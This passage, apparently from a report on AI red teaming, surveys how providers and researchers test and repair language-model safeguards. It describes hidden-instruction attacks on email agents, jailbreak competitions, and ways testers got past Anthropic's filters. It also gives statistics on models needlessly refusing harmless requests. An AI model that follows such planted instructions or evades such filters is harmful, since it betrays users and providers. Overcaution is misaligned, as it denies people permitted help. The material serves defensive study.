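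According to Fabian and Rosenblatt, the vast majority of AI security problems appear only when a company builds the model into a product that can take actions and read sensitive information. In one Microsoft operation, for example, the team combined several weaknesses in a single application. They identified the application's internal functions, used hidden instructions to make the application produce a script that called them, and ran the script to extract private user data.

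Providers also decide how much of the safeguards testers can see. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes jailbreak tests by four private firms with "grey-box" access, which is more than a customer has but less than full inspection. When the safeguards blocked an attack, the testing interface showed the firms at which stage it was blocked, so they could concentrate on the likely weak points. OpenAI's internal testers could see more, including the model's written reasoning and the private policies behind the safeguards.

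Giving testers inside knowledge makes a test harder for the product to pass. If these testers cannot break the safeguards, an outsider with the same skill and time would probably fail too. If they succeed, an outsider might still need much longer to find the same attack.

### Instructions, rules and records

Before they start, testers need to know what the product does, which safeguards it has, which risks matter most and how to report a finding. Microsoft recommends an open-ended first round, in which testers look for anything that troubles them. From the results, the organisers compile a list of harms with definitions and examples, which testers use and add to in later rounds. Testers who began with a fixed list would be less likely to find unexpected harms.

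The interface affects what testers find. Testers can send thousands of prompts through a programming interface, while using the finished product shows them what customers will see. OpenAI has also used special platforms that show several answers side by side.

Google's rules of engagement limit its testers to systems that its parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages. Testers may not bribe, coerce or threaten anyone, or touch real customer data. If they find a flaw that might expose such data, they stop before reaching it and continue the simulation with synthetic accounts. Real attackers don't follow these rules, so an exercise can only approximate what they would do.

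Google's testers also keep a detailed log of everything they do. Others can audit it, which protects the testers and the company's live systems. During the exercise, the log helps defenders tell the red team from a real intruder, and afterwards the two sides compare it with what the defenders detected. If the red team gets in unnoticed, it has found both a flaw and a failure to detect the attack.

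For each finding, testers typically record the date, the prompt, the output and an identifier that helps others reproduce it. Ahmad and colleagues add the type of harm, a risk level and the reasons for that level. Microsoft considers a shared spreadsheet enough in most cases. It also lets testers see one another's examples, which gives them ideas and prevents duplicate work.

A finding can be hard to reproduce because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Fabian and Rosenblatt compare attacking AI to social engineering, the manipulation of people, because both depend on persuasion and neither works every time. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. A tester who tries such an attack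 only once will almost certainly miss a weakness that a persistent attacker can exploit.

Microsoft's test of the image generator allowed for this. The team wrote prompts that mentioned people such as a secretary and a boss without stating their sex, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. Fifty runs are enough to show a strong stereotype but too few to rule out a rare fault. A fault that appears in 2% of pictures has a 36% chance of not appearing in any of the 50 runs.

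### Rating a finding and handing it over

Conventional security flaws are usually easy to reproduce and explain, and experts can easily judge their severity. Harmful content is harder to assess because, after finding one bad answer, Bullwinkel and colleagues may not know how often the prompt produces it, why it does so, or which other prompts would have the same effect. People may also disagree about whether the answer is harmful.

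The provider therefore needs a written policy to judge the examples against. After an exercise, OpenAI's staff check whether an existing policy covers each result and, if so, whether the model broke it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change what they want the model to do.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI rated jailbreaks in two steps. Staff first measured how much forbidden help a jailbreak made available. If it added real help, they then measured how much of its ability the model lost, since some jailbreaks get an answer but make it worse. For cybersecurity, they first used part of ExploitBench, a test in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks, and then the full set for the cases that needed it.

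The four outside firms found no jailbreak that met these criteria, but OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got help with developing attacks, and the company added mitigations. The firms' result was therefore weak evidence that no vulnerabilities remained.

Each company rates severity on its own scale, so a finding rated "severe" at one may not be at another. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release, that it was working with others in the industry on a common rating system for jailbreaks.

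Testers then pass their findings to people who can fix the problems. Google's testers write up each attack as a narrative for the teams concerned. OpenAI asks outside testers for the full record of an attack so its staff can reproduce it, and it has a team on call around the clock for new discoveries.

A repair often lowers the risk without removing it. Engineers can defend against hidden instructions by cleaning the incoming text and training the model to prioritize some sources of instructions over others. Even with these defenses, Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model that reads untrusted text can produce any output, including any private information it was given. The maker of an email assistant should therefore also limit what the assistant can read and do.

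The same team doubts that engineers will ever make a model impossible to jailbreak. Theoretical work suggests that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. A realistic aim, borrowed from computer security, is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it.

### Turning findings into repeatable tests

Red teaming with outside experts is slow and expensive, so providers try to reuse the findings. When testers explored DALL-E 3 freely, they found gaps in its protections against misleading pictures, sexual content and images of self-harm. OpenAI gave GPT-4 some of their prompts and had it write many more like them. DALL-E 3 receives its requests through a language model, so OpenAI used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether that model refused each forbidden request or rewrote it to make it acceptable. Staff could repeat this test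 cheaply on later versions.

Some reusable findings come from faults that nobody provoked. While testing GPT-4o's speech features, red teamers heard the model imitate the user's voice. This could help a fraudster and would unsettle an ordinary customer. OpenAI built a test that detects when the model departs from its approved voices.

Before Astra's release, OpenAI repeated known jailbreaks and systematic variations of them. It found no material regressions, and none of the old cyber jailbreaks or their variations produced a successful attack on ExploitBench. In a separate test with a fixed set of hostile prompts, Astra refused 91.5% of those on cybersecurity, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison puts the older model at a disadvantage, because attacker models had written the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. To check that Astra had not just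 learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model it had not used in training.

Outside organisations maintain repeatable tests too. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran 1,810 hidden-instruction attacks on Astra with its safeguards on. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an 8.5% chance would still be useful to a criminal who can send millions of emails.

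A good set of tests also includes harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test made only of attacks. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the additional unnecessary refusals mostly affected legitimate researchers.

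### What tools do and what still needs people

Microsoft's team could no longer test every product by hand, so it built PyRIT, a free software toolkit. PyRIT can write variations on a prompt, disguise them, hold a conversation with the target and score the answers. With it, the team can also repeat an attack enough times to estimate how often it works.

Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)* describes a simpler scanner based on PyRIT. By default, it sends ten hostile prompts in each of four categories: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. The user can add disguised versions of all 40. The main result is the attack success rate, the percentage of attacks that drew an undesirable answer. Even if none of the 40 prompts succeeds, the true rate on similar prompts could still be 7%. The scanner handles only text and single exchanges, so it would miss a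 chatbot that reinforces a user's despair over an hour of conversation.

Larger providers automate red teaming on a greater scale. One part of OpenAI's automated testing of Astra used about 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, equivalent to one chip running for almost 23 years. That figure includes only the computing used by the model under attack, not the models attacking it.

Red teams can use AI to judge answers as well as to generate attacks, but its judgements are more reliable in some subjects than in others. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that a model is good at identifying hate speech and explicit sexual material in answers. It is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team has relied on specialists. Ahmad and colleagues expect judging to get harder as models become more capable, because testers will need more knowledge to recognise a dangerous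 answer.

People are also needed to check what a successful attack proves. In one test of Astra's abilities, OpenAI's experts told the model to break into a web browser and were not allowed to give it any ideas. Astra built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, and asked the model to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Without the experts, OpenAI might have recorded the first result as a break-in to the public version.

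Cultural knowledge is difficult to automate because harms differ from place to place. Microsoft's team tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The later stage of training, which includes safety training, had been done only in English, but the models' refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. All four languages have plenty of text to learn from, and the team does not know whether the result holds for languages with less. Translating the prompts would not be enough, because a joke that is harmless in one country may be an ethnic insult in another, and a tester has to know this to write the prompt or recognise a bad answer.

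Judging emotional harm requires someone who can imagine how an answer will feel to the reader. Microsoft's team tests responses to distressed users by playing people who have lost a loved one, want mental health advice or intend to hurt themselves. The company is writing guidelines for these tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines contain scenarios, examples of acceptable and risky answers, and possible harms ranked by severity. Testers who do this work see a lot of disturbing material, and a later section covers their welfare.

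OpenAI has since automated part of this work. For Astra, it simulated users in long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and checked every reply against its policies. This method can cover far more conversations than a human team, but detects only what the policies already count as harmful.

### An exercise on the email assistant

The maker of the email assistant might start by considering a fraudster who sends customers messages with hidden instructions, and an honest customer who gets a misleading summary. It would recruit a security tester, a bank's fraud investigator and several ordinary users who speak the customers' languages. They would attack the complete product in mailboxes of invented messages, first with its filter off and then with it on. For each successful attack, they would record the message, the settings, the number of attempts and the possible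 loss. Engineers would fix the worst weaknesses first. A tool would then send hundreds of variations of the attacks, along with harmless mail, to check that the filter stops the fraud without blocking genuine invoices.

### What the teams leave out

Microsoft's team describes only five of its more than 80 operations in detail, and it found at least one weakness in each. Its report doesn't say how many weaknesses the team found, how many engineers repaired or how many both missed, so readers cannot tell whether the five are typical. Teams have good reasons to withhold some details. Ahmad and colleagues point out that publishing a new jailbreak can help people who want to misuse the model, and OpenAI keeps parts of its safeguards report private for the same reason. Even so, readers learn mostly about the flaws that a team is willing to discuss.

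Outside testing only partly solves this problem. OpenAI decided what the four firms could see when they tested Astra and what counted as a serious finding. It gives no names, hours or number of attempts in its account of their work, so the clean result could reflect strong safeguards or a short search. The firms have tested several of OpenAI's models and know its safeguards well, but they may also want OpenAI to hire them again.

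OpenAI's system card for Astra gave incorrect scores on a set of health tests because the company had configured the tests wrongly. It corrected the scores 19 days after publishing the card.

None of the three companies' accounts reports how often serious flaws were discovered after a product had passed its tests. A provider that knew of 40 serious flaws a year after release, 30 of which its testers had recorded beforehand, could calculate that testing had caught 75% of the known flaws. That figure would leave out undiscovered flaws. It also would not measure how much harm the testing had prevented, since some of the 30 flaws might never have hurt anyone.

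## Experiments on how well assessments and red teams find harms

A provider can complete every step of an assessment or a red-team exercise and still miss an important harm. Researchers have tested how well these methods work by comparing tools and instructions, counting successful attacks under common rules, and checking foreseen risks against news reports of real incidents. They mostly count broken safeguards and ideas about possible harms, because they can't count harms that never happened.

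### Tools that help developers foresee harms

*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that developers use while they write prompts for a language model. It shows news reports about AI incidents relevant to the developer's project. It also uses a language model to suggest possible uses of the project, who might be affected and how they might be harmed. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, lacks the interactive diagram in which developers can add and edit harms.

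The researchers recruited 42 people at Google, half of them software engineers, and gave 14 people each of three aids: Farsight, Farsight Lite, or a written guide. The guide combined Microsoft's harm-modelling questions with an academic list of harms. Each person first spent up to ten minutes listing, without help, the harms an email summariser could do. They then used their aid to list the harms of a filter for toxic text. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser without the aid, so the researchers could see whether they had learned anything from using it.

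On average, people who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms than at the start, and those who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more. Those who had used the written guide listed 0.14 fewer. At the start, most participants thought first about technical faults, such as a wrong summary. After using any of the aids, more of them began by considering who would use the product and for what.

It is less clear that the extra harms were worth finding. Seven raters judged the likelihood and severity of the 989 harms that participants listed, and their average ratings did not change significantly after participants used any of the aids. But the raters hardly agreed. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Ratings this inconsistent could easily hide a real difference in quality. The last task also came right after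 the aid, so the experiment did not test whether the new habits lasted.

Companies often assess products in teams. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops with 54 people. Six teams discussed a companion chatbot, and four discussed a system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. Half the teams had an AI assistant that could give hints, refine and group ideas, and find related incidents. The teams produced these totals:

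| Product | Type of idea | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Risks | 96 | 80 |
| Chatbot | Mitigations | 78 | 54 |
| Chatbot | Benefits | 68 | 29 |
| Kidney allocation | Risks | 46 | 42 |
| Kidney allocation | Mitigations | 59 | 29 |
| Kidney allocation | Benefits | 33 | 27 |

For the chatbot, the teams with AI produced 48% more ideas. For kidney allocation, the paper reports an increase of 22%, but its counts add up to 138 ideas with AI and 98 without, an increase of 41%. All these figures overstate how much the assistant helped teams find harms, because the number of risks rose by only 20% for the chatbot and 10% for kidney allocation. With two teams in each group, a difference of four risks for kidney allocation could easily be due to chance.

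Paid raters with legal or engineering backgrounds scored the chatbot risks from teams with AI as more plausible and more severe. Their scores showed no such difference for kidney allocation, where Govers and colleagues suspect that current AI lacks the necessary expertise. They also noticed that the AI mostly suggested failures of the model itself, while people thought more about long-term effects on society. Teams generated fewer than a quarter of their ideas directly with the AI. They used it mainly when they ran out of ideas or time, and one participant said that under time pressure the team became less critical of the AI's suggestions.

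The assistant also made participants less anxious about being responsible for a product like the chatbot, and more comfortable using it themselves or recommending it to a friend (2.74 out of 5, compared with 1.97). Teams that used the assistant had found more risks but also proposed more mitigations, which may have reassured them. Nobody had built those mitigations, so an assessment like this could make a team more comfortable with a product that is no safer than before.

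Other studies measure people's opinions of the finished document. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) describes a template developed with 14 practitioners and 6 compliance experts. The researchers filled it in for an AI meeting assistant, and thirteen other people compared the result with a conventional report. They rated the new report more complete and broader in scope. But both reports contained the same risks under different headings, so the study could not show whether the template helps a team find more risks.

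*RiskRAG* (2025) describes a tool that drafts a model's risk report from other models' documentation and a database of past incidents. Fifty developers rated the tool's reports above existing ones on every measure. *RiskLens* (2026) presents a tool that ranks past incidents by their relevance to a new product, based on the product's technical features and how people will use it. People are more likely to act on a report they find clear, but their approval is weak evidence that the report covers the right harms.

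### Foreseen risks and recorded incidents

One way to check whether people foresee the right harms is to compare the harms they list with what later goes wrong. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) came close to this. It collected the risks that developers described in model cards, the documents that accompany models on Hugging Face. It then compared those risks with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile largely from news reports.

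| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of the incidents. The maker of an email assistant would find little in model cards about these harms, though they are the ones it most needs to consider. Developers reasonably paid more attention to bias and technical failures, which together accounted for about half of the incidents.

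These percentages show how each group divides its attention, so a developer who adds a hundred warnings about bias will lower the share for fraud even if all the fraud warnings remain. News reports also favour sudden harms with an obvious cause, which may explain why the database offers so little support for the researchers' concern about jobs and inequality. Rao and colleagues regard that concern as forward-looking.

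Developers don't have to complete the model cards, and many don't. Of 64,116 cards with a section on risk, about 85% had no substantive information in that section, usually because the developer had left the default text in place.

### Who tests and what they are told

In 2022 Anthropic collected about 39,000 attacks on its language models from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. This was an early attempt to red team at scale, and researchers have since used the data to study what such testers look for. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) identifies several weaknesses in studies from this period: raters often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded, most testers were white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and testers who can choose freely tend to return to familiar attacks or weaknesses that are easy to exploit.

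Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave testers more specific instructions. A program built each instruction by randomly combining up to five elements, including the rule the model should break, the kind of use to imitate and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target. In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a model. The researchers mapped a sample of these conversations by topic, alongside samples from the Anthropic study and the DEF CON exercise. Their testers' conversations were less clustered than those in the other two samples, even though the instructions were narrower.

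The instructions strongly influenced what the testers covered. A quarter of the sampled conversations concerned bias about women, gender or race, compared with 4% in the Anthropic sample and 1% in the DEF CON sample. Such instructions are useful if the organisers have chosen the right topics, but they do not replace the open-ended first round that Microsoft recommends.

The study also tested whether the results depend on who the testers and raters are. For attacks that targeted a group, half the testers belonged to that group. Some of these conversations were rated by members of the group, some by outsiders and some by both. Two people rated each conversation and explained their reasons. If their ratings differed by at least two points on a four-point scale, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating.

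Weidinger and colleagues report that ratings were more sensitive when raters belonged to the group a remark targeted. Members may recognise insults that outsiders miss, or they may set a lower bar for what counts as an insult, and there is no independent correct answer to settle which. The researchers argue that members have a better claim to judge such remarks. A provider that uses matched raters for this reason can expect a higher reported failure rate for the same model, and that rate is not comparable with one from unmatched raters.

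### Manual and automated attacks

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compared people who attacked by hand with people who used programs. The data came from Crucible, a public platform where users try to break protected language models. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges. Only 2% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried.

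Users who automated at least some of their attempts on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for users who worked only by hand. Fully automated attacks succeeded 76.9% of the time, and attacks that combined automation with manual work succeeded 63.1% of the time. Automation did best on challenges that required systematic searching. On some challenges that required creative reasoning, successful manual attempts were about five times faster.

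The gap of 22 percentage points probably exaggerates the benefit of automation, because users chose their own method. People who write a program to attack a model are likely to be more skilled and determined than people who type a few messages out of curiosity. Users also automated their attacks in only 347 user-challenge pairs, about 5% of the total.

The researchers added to the problem by inferring automation from users' behaviour. As a first step, they labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so people who gave up quickly counted as manual testers. An experiment that randomly assigned people to manual or automated testing and gave everyone the same amount of time would compare the methods more fairly. Mulla and colleagues themselves recommend that people devise the strategy and programs carry it out.

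### Public competitions

Competitions bring in far more testers than a provider could hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. It tested AI agents, which can use tools to act as well as answer. The agents were built on 22 models and placed in 44 simulated settings. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get them to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

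The failure rate depends on what one counts. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, while the rate by session was 12.7%, and participants eventually got every model to commit every type of violation they were aiming for. A provider could accurately report any one of these results, and the choice could make the same agents look fairly safe or completely unsafe. This is possible because red teaming has no standard measure of success, a problem that *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) identifies.

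The success rate also depended on the route of attack. Participants succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they addressed the agent directly and in 27.1% when they hid instructions in material that the agent read. The higher rate is more relevant to the maker of an email assistant, because the assistant reads messages that other people write.

Gray Swan then held a competition on attacking AI agents with hidden instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and did not reveal it in its final reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main rounds, participants got Gemini to carry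 out all 37 harmful actions, but Claude only 13.

A few people had a large influence on the results. One participant wrote a family of 63 near-identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If that person had not entered, several models might have looked safer. A provider's red team may not include anyone as talented, which is one reason a small team's failure to break a model is hard to interpret.

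The researchers also tested whether attacks that had succeeded on one model worked on others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude. A provider that tests a strong new model with old attacks on weaker ones may therefore find no problems even if the new model is vulnerable to other attacks.

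Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their figures as failure rates in real use. Participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, information a real attacker usually lacks. However, they had only one turn to succeed. The models in the study are also old now. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, says Gray Swan has repeated the competition over several rounds in 2026, the latest in August.

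### What a clean result means

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time somebody uses it. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, a statistician sets this chance at 5% and solves for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n tests show no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce no failures in n tests less than 5% of the time. The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

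The limit for 3,000 clean tests is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If customers use the product 10 million times, the result is compatible with up to 10,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the tests cannot show this. The company would need 3 million clean tests to lower the limit to ten failures in 10 million uses.

Even this conclusion requires the tests to be independent. If the 3,000 tests consist of 30 prompts with 100 variations each, and the variations of a prompt tend to succeed or fail together, the company has learned little more than it would from 30 tests. The limit is then close to 10%, or almost a million failures in 10 million uses.

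A reviewer or automated classifier also has to recognise each failure. Ofcom notes that reviewers, especially inexperienced ones, can miss or misjudge harmful content, and that classifiers make mistakes too. If reviewers catch only half of the failures, the upper limit after 3,000 apparently clean tests doubles to 20,000 failures in 10 million uses.

The most important condition is that the tests are a random sample of the uses the company wants to draw conclusions about. Red-team tests never meet it, because testers deliberately choose inputs that they expect to cause trouble. Weidinger and colleagues' comparison of topics shows how far these can be from what troubles real users. Alongside the three red-teaming samples, they mapped conversations that users of another AI system had flagged because it behaved badly:

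| Topic | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Image analysis and software | 13% | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21% | 0.9% | 1% |

Two topics that made up 43% of users' complaints barely appeared in any of the red-teaming samples. Many of these complaints may have been about answers that were useless but harmless. Users are also unlikely to flag an answer that helps them commit a crime, so complaints are a poor measure of misuse. Still, a red team could run thousands of tests like those in the samples, find no problems, and learn almost nothing about bad advice.

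For example, suppose 1% of the email assistant's 10 million uses involve summarising a hospital letter, and 5% of those summaries leave out something the patient needs to know. That makes 5,000 failures. A red team that sends 3,000 fraudulent messages would find none of them, however skilled it was.

The 3/n rule does not work for attacks either, because attackers don't choose inputs at random and their chance of success can change when somebody has a new idea. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attacks on several models began to succeed more often between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found effective strategies and reused them. A company that stopped after 3,000 attempts would have missed that change.

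A provider therefore needs separate evidence about ordinary use and about attacks. For ordinary use, it can test a random sample of realistic requests and apply the 3/n rule if it finds no failures. For attacks, it can report who tried, what access they had and how long they searched without success.

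## Before-and-after tests of whether repairs work

After a red team finds a failure, the provider has to choose a repair and check that it worked. The most direct check is to attack the system before and after the repair and compare the failure rates. A useful comparison also includes how much extra computing the repair requires and how many harmless requests the system now refuses.

### The repairs open to a provider

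Further training changes how a model responds to a request. Engineers can train it on examples of good answers and refusals, or reward the answers that people or another model prefer. In *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, points out that such training leaves the model's underlying abilities in place. A user may still get forbidden help by rewording a request or splitting it into steps. Someone who can train the model may undo the repair with a few dozen harmful examples. Repeated repairs can also make the model refuse legitimate requests, such as medical questions.

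Engineers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing documents from its training data or training it to forget. But much of what helps people modify a virus also helps them make a vaccine, and a model may infer the missing parts from what remains. An experimental method described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* instead confines such knowledge to separate modules that a provider can switch on or off, so it could give a vetted laboratory the full model and everyone else the restricted one.

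A filter checks what users send and what the model answers, without changing the model itself. It may be a second language model instructed to look for harm, a smaller model trained for the purpose, or a probe, which uses very little compute to detect warning signs in the model's internal calculations. Human reviewers are better at ambiguous cases, but they are slow and have to read customers' private messages.

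Some filters are ordinary program code. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* describes an automated attacker that changed its strategy over hundreds of rounds to make a model reveal secrets. In this 2026 evaluation, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in the application's own code, which examined each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, a program can detect a known secret much more easily than it can recognise a fraudulent email.

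Redesigning a product limits the damage a failure can do. The developers of the video-processing product that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested isolated the faulty component from the network, so a similar flaw in it would now give an attacker less access. If the email assistant needs approval to send messages, a hidden instruction can still corrupt a draft, but the customer has a chance to notice before approving it.

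Limits on access change who can attempt the harm. A provider can verify identities, release a model to a few customers first, or give medical researchers a version with fewer restrictions than the public one. These limits work only if people who would misuse the model cannot open or take over an approved account.

Delaying a release gives the company time to make other repairs, but repairs nothing by itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes thresholds at which developers may pause a model's release or further development until their mitigations are sufficient. Delay also gives outsiders time to build their own defences, which the next section covers.

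### Repeated rounds on Llama 2 and Phi-3

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports an early test of whether further training reduces the failures that red teamers find. More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights, attacked the company's chat models. After each exercise, Meta used the results to train the model further, and testers attacked the new version. For the smallest model, prompts that drew an answer breaking Meta's rules fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per tester per hour over several rounds.

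An advantage of this measure is that testers can think of new attacks as the model improves. But the figure would also fall if the most inventive testers left or the others grew tired, even if the model had not changed. Meta also found that each new version refused, on average, 90% of the prompts that had worked on the previous one. This is weaker evidence, because Meta had used data from the same exercises in training.

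The more safety training Meta added, the more often the model refused legitimate requests. Such refusals remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on 210 prompts that Meta had written to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how Microsoft trained and tested its Phi-3 models in repeated rounds. In each round, engineers assembled safety examples, trained the model on them, and used benchmarks to choose which versions the red team would attack. The engineers then used the weaknesses the red team found to prepare the next round of training. After several rounds, the models gave 75% fewer harmful answers, on average, to a set of the red team's prompts.

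Microsoft's engineers had written some of the training examples in response to the red team's reports, so the 75% partly measures how well the models had learned to refuse known kinds of attack. The later model Phi-3.5-MoE still produced violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages testers tried when they engaged it in role-play over several messages.

Microsoft also compared refusals of harmful and harmless prompts on a public test called XSTest:

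| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Models that refused more harmful prompts usually refused more harmless ones too. But Llama 3 refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones than Phi-3-medium, so a provider whose repair causes many needless refusals may be able to find a better repair.

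The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes the next round. In two weeks, the red team found several risky behaviours, which Microsoft addressed with more training. The team also used a program to find strings of text that bypassed Phi-3-medium's safeguards. These strings did not work on Phi-4, but that is weak evidence of how Phi-4 would handle strings designed for it.

### Why a retest needs new attacks

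In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), testers who adapted their attacks to each defence fully or substantially broke 12 well-known published defences. A provider that only repeats its old attacks after a repair therefore learns whether the repair blocks those attacks, but not whether a determined person can get round it.

Ordinary software has the same problem. *P2Patch* (2026) examines automated repairs that blocked the attack they were written to stop. For about two in five of these repairs, 41 in all, a further search found another attack that got past the repair. A company that stopped testing once the original attack was blocked would have accepted all of these incomplete repairs.

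Repeating the old attacks is still a good way to start. *PatchBench* (2026) collects cases in which a particular model gave clear, usable help with something harmful. It leaves out vague answers because testers could not tell whether a repair had removed them. After a repair, researchers can repeat the original prompt, then try similar prompts to see whether the repair has damaged related behaviour. For the email assistant, the testers would first resend the message whose hidden instructions had worked. They would then explain the repair to an experienced attacker and ask for a way around it.

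### Anthropic's filters, in two generations

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested filters that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. The researchers started with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in plain language. One such list permits high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote requests and answers on both kinds of subject, and the researchers translated, reworded and disguised them. They used the results to train one filter to check requests and another to check answers. The second filter checks each answer as the model writes it and can stop it mid-sentence.

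Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitting 113 reports. None of them got the prototype to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical as a product.

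One report seemed to succeed at first, but the researchers found that the filter had worked. The surrounding software had kept sending text for up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the filter flagged the answer. A test of the filter alone would have missed this delay.

The researchers also used a sample of the testers' prompts to compare repairs:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
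|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and a filter on requests | 2% |
| Safety training and filters on requests and answers | 0.5% |

The filters worked far better against these attacks than safety training did. Even the unprotected model gave few harmful answers, probably because testers had reworded the forbidden questions so much that their meaning changed.

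Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks, including kinds of disguise withheld from the filters' training. The filters cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to under 5%. They also increased the computation required by 23.7% and the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure is a rough estimate because it reflects about 19 additional refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The 3,000 hours of human attacks targeted the prototype, so they are only indirect evidence for the more practical version.

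*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two weaknesses that later testing exposed in this design. Testers could scatter a forbidden request among harmless text, or get the model to answer in code names or riddles that looked innocent when read without the request. Anthropic's repair was a single filter that considers the request and the answer together. This filter required more computing, so the researchers added a first check that needs little computing and passes only suspicious conversations to the full filter. In the final version, the first check is a probe, which passes on about 5.5% of conversations.

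| Version | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| With a cheap first check | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A weakness counted as serious if one attack drew harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions.

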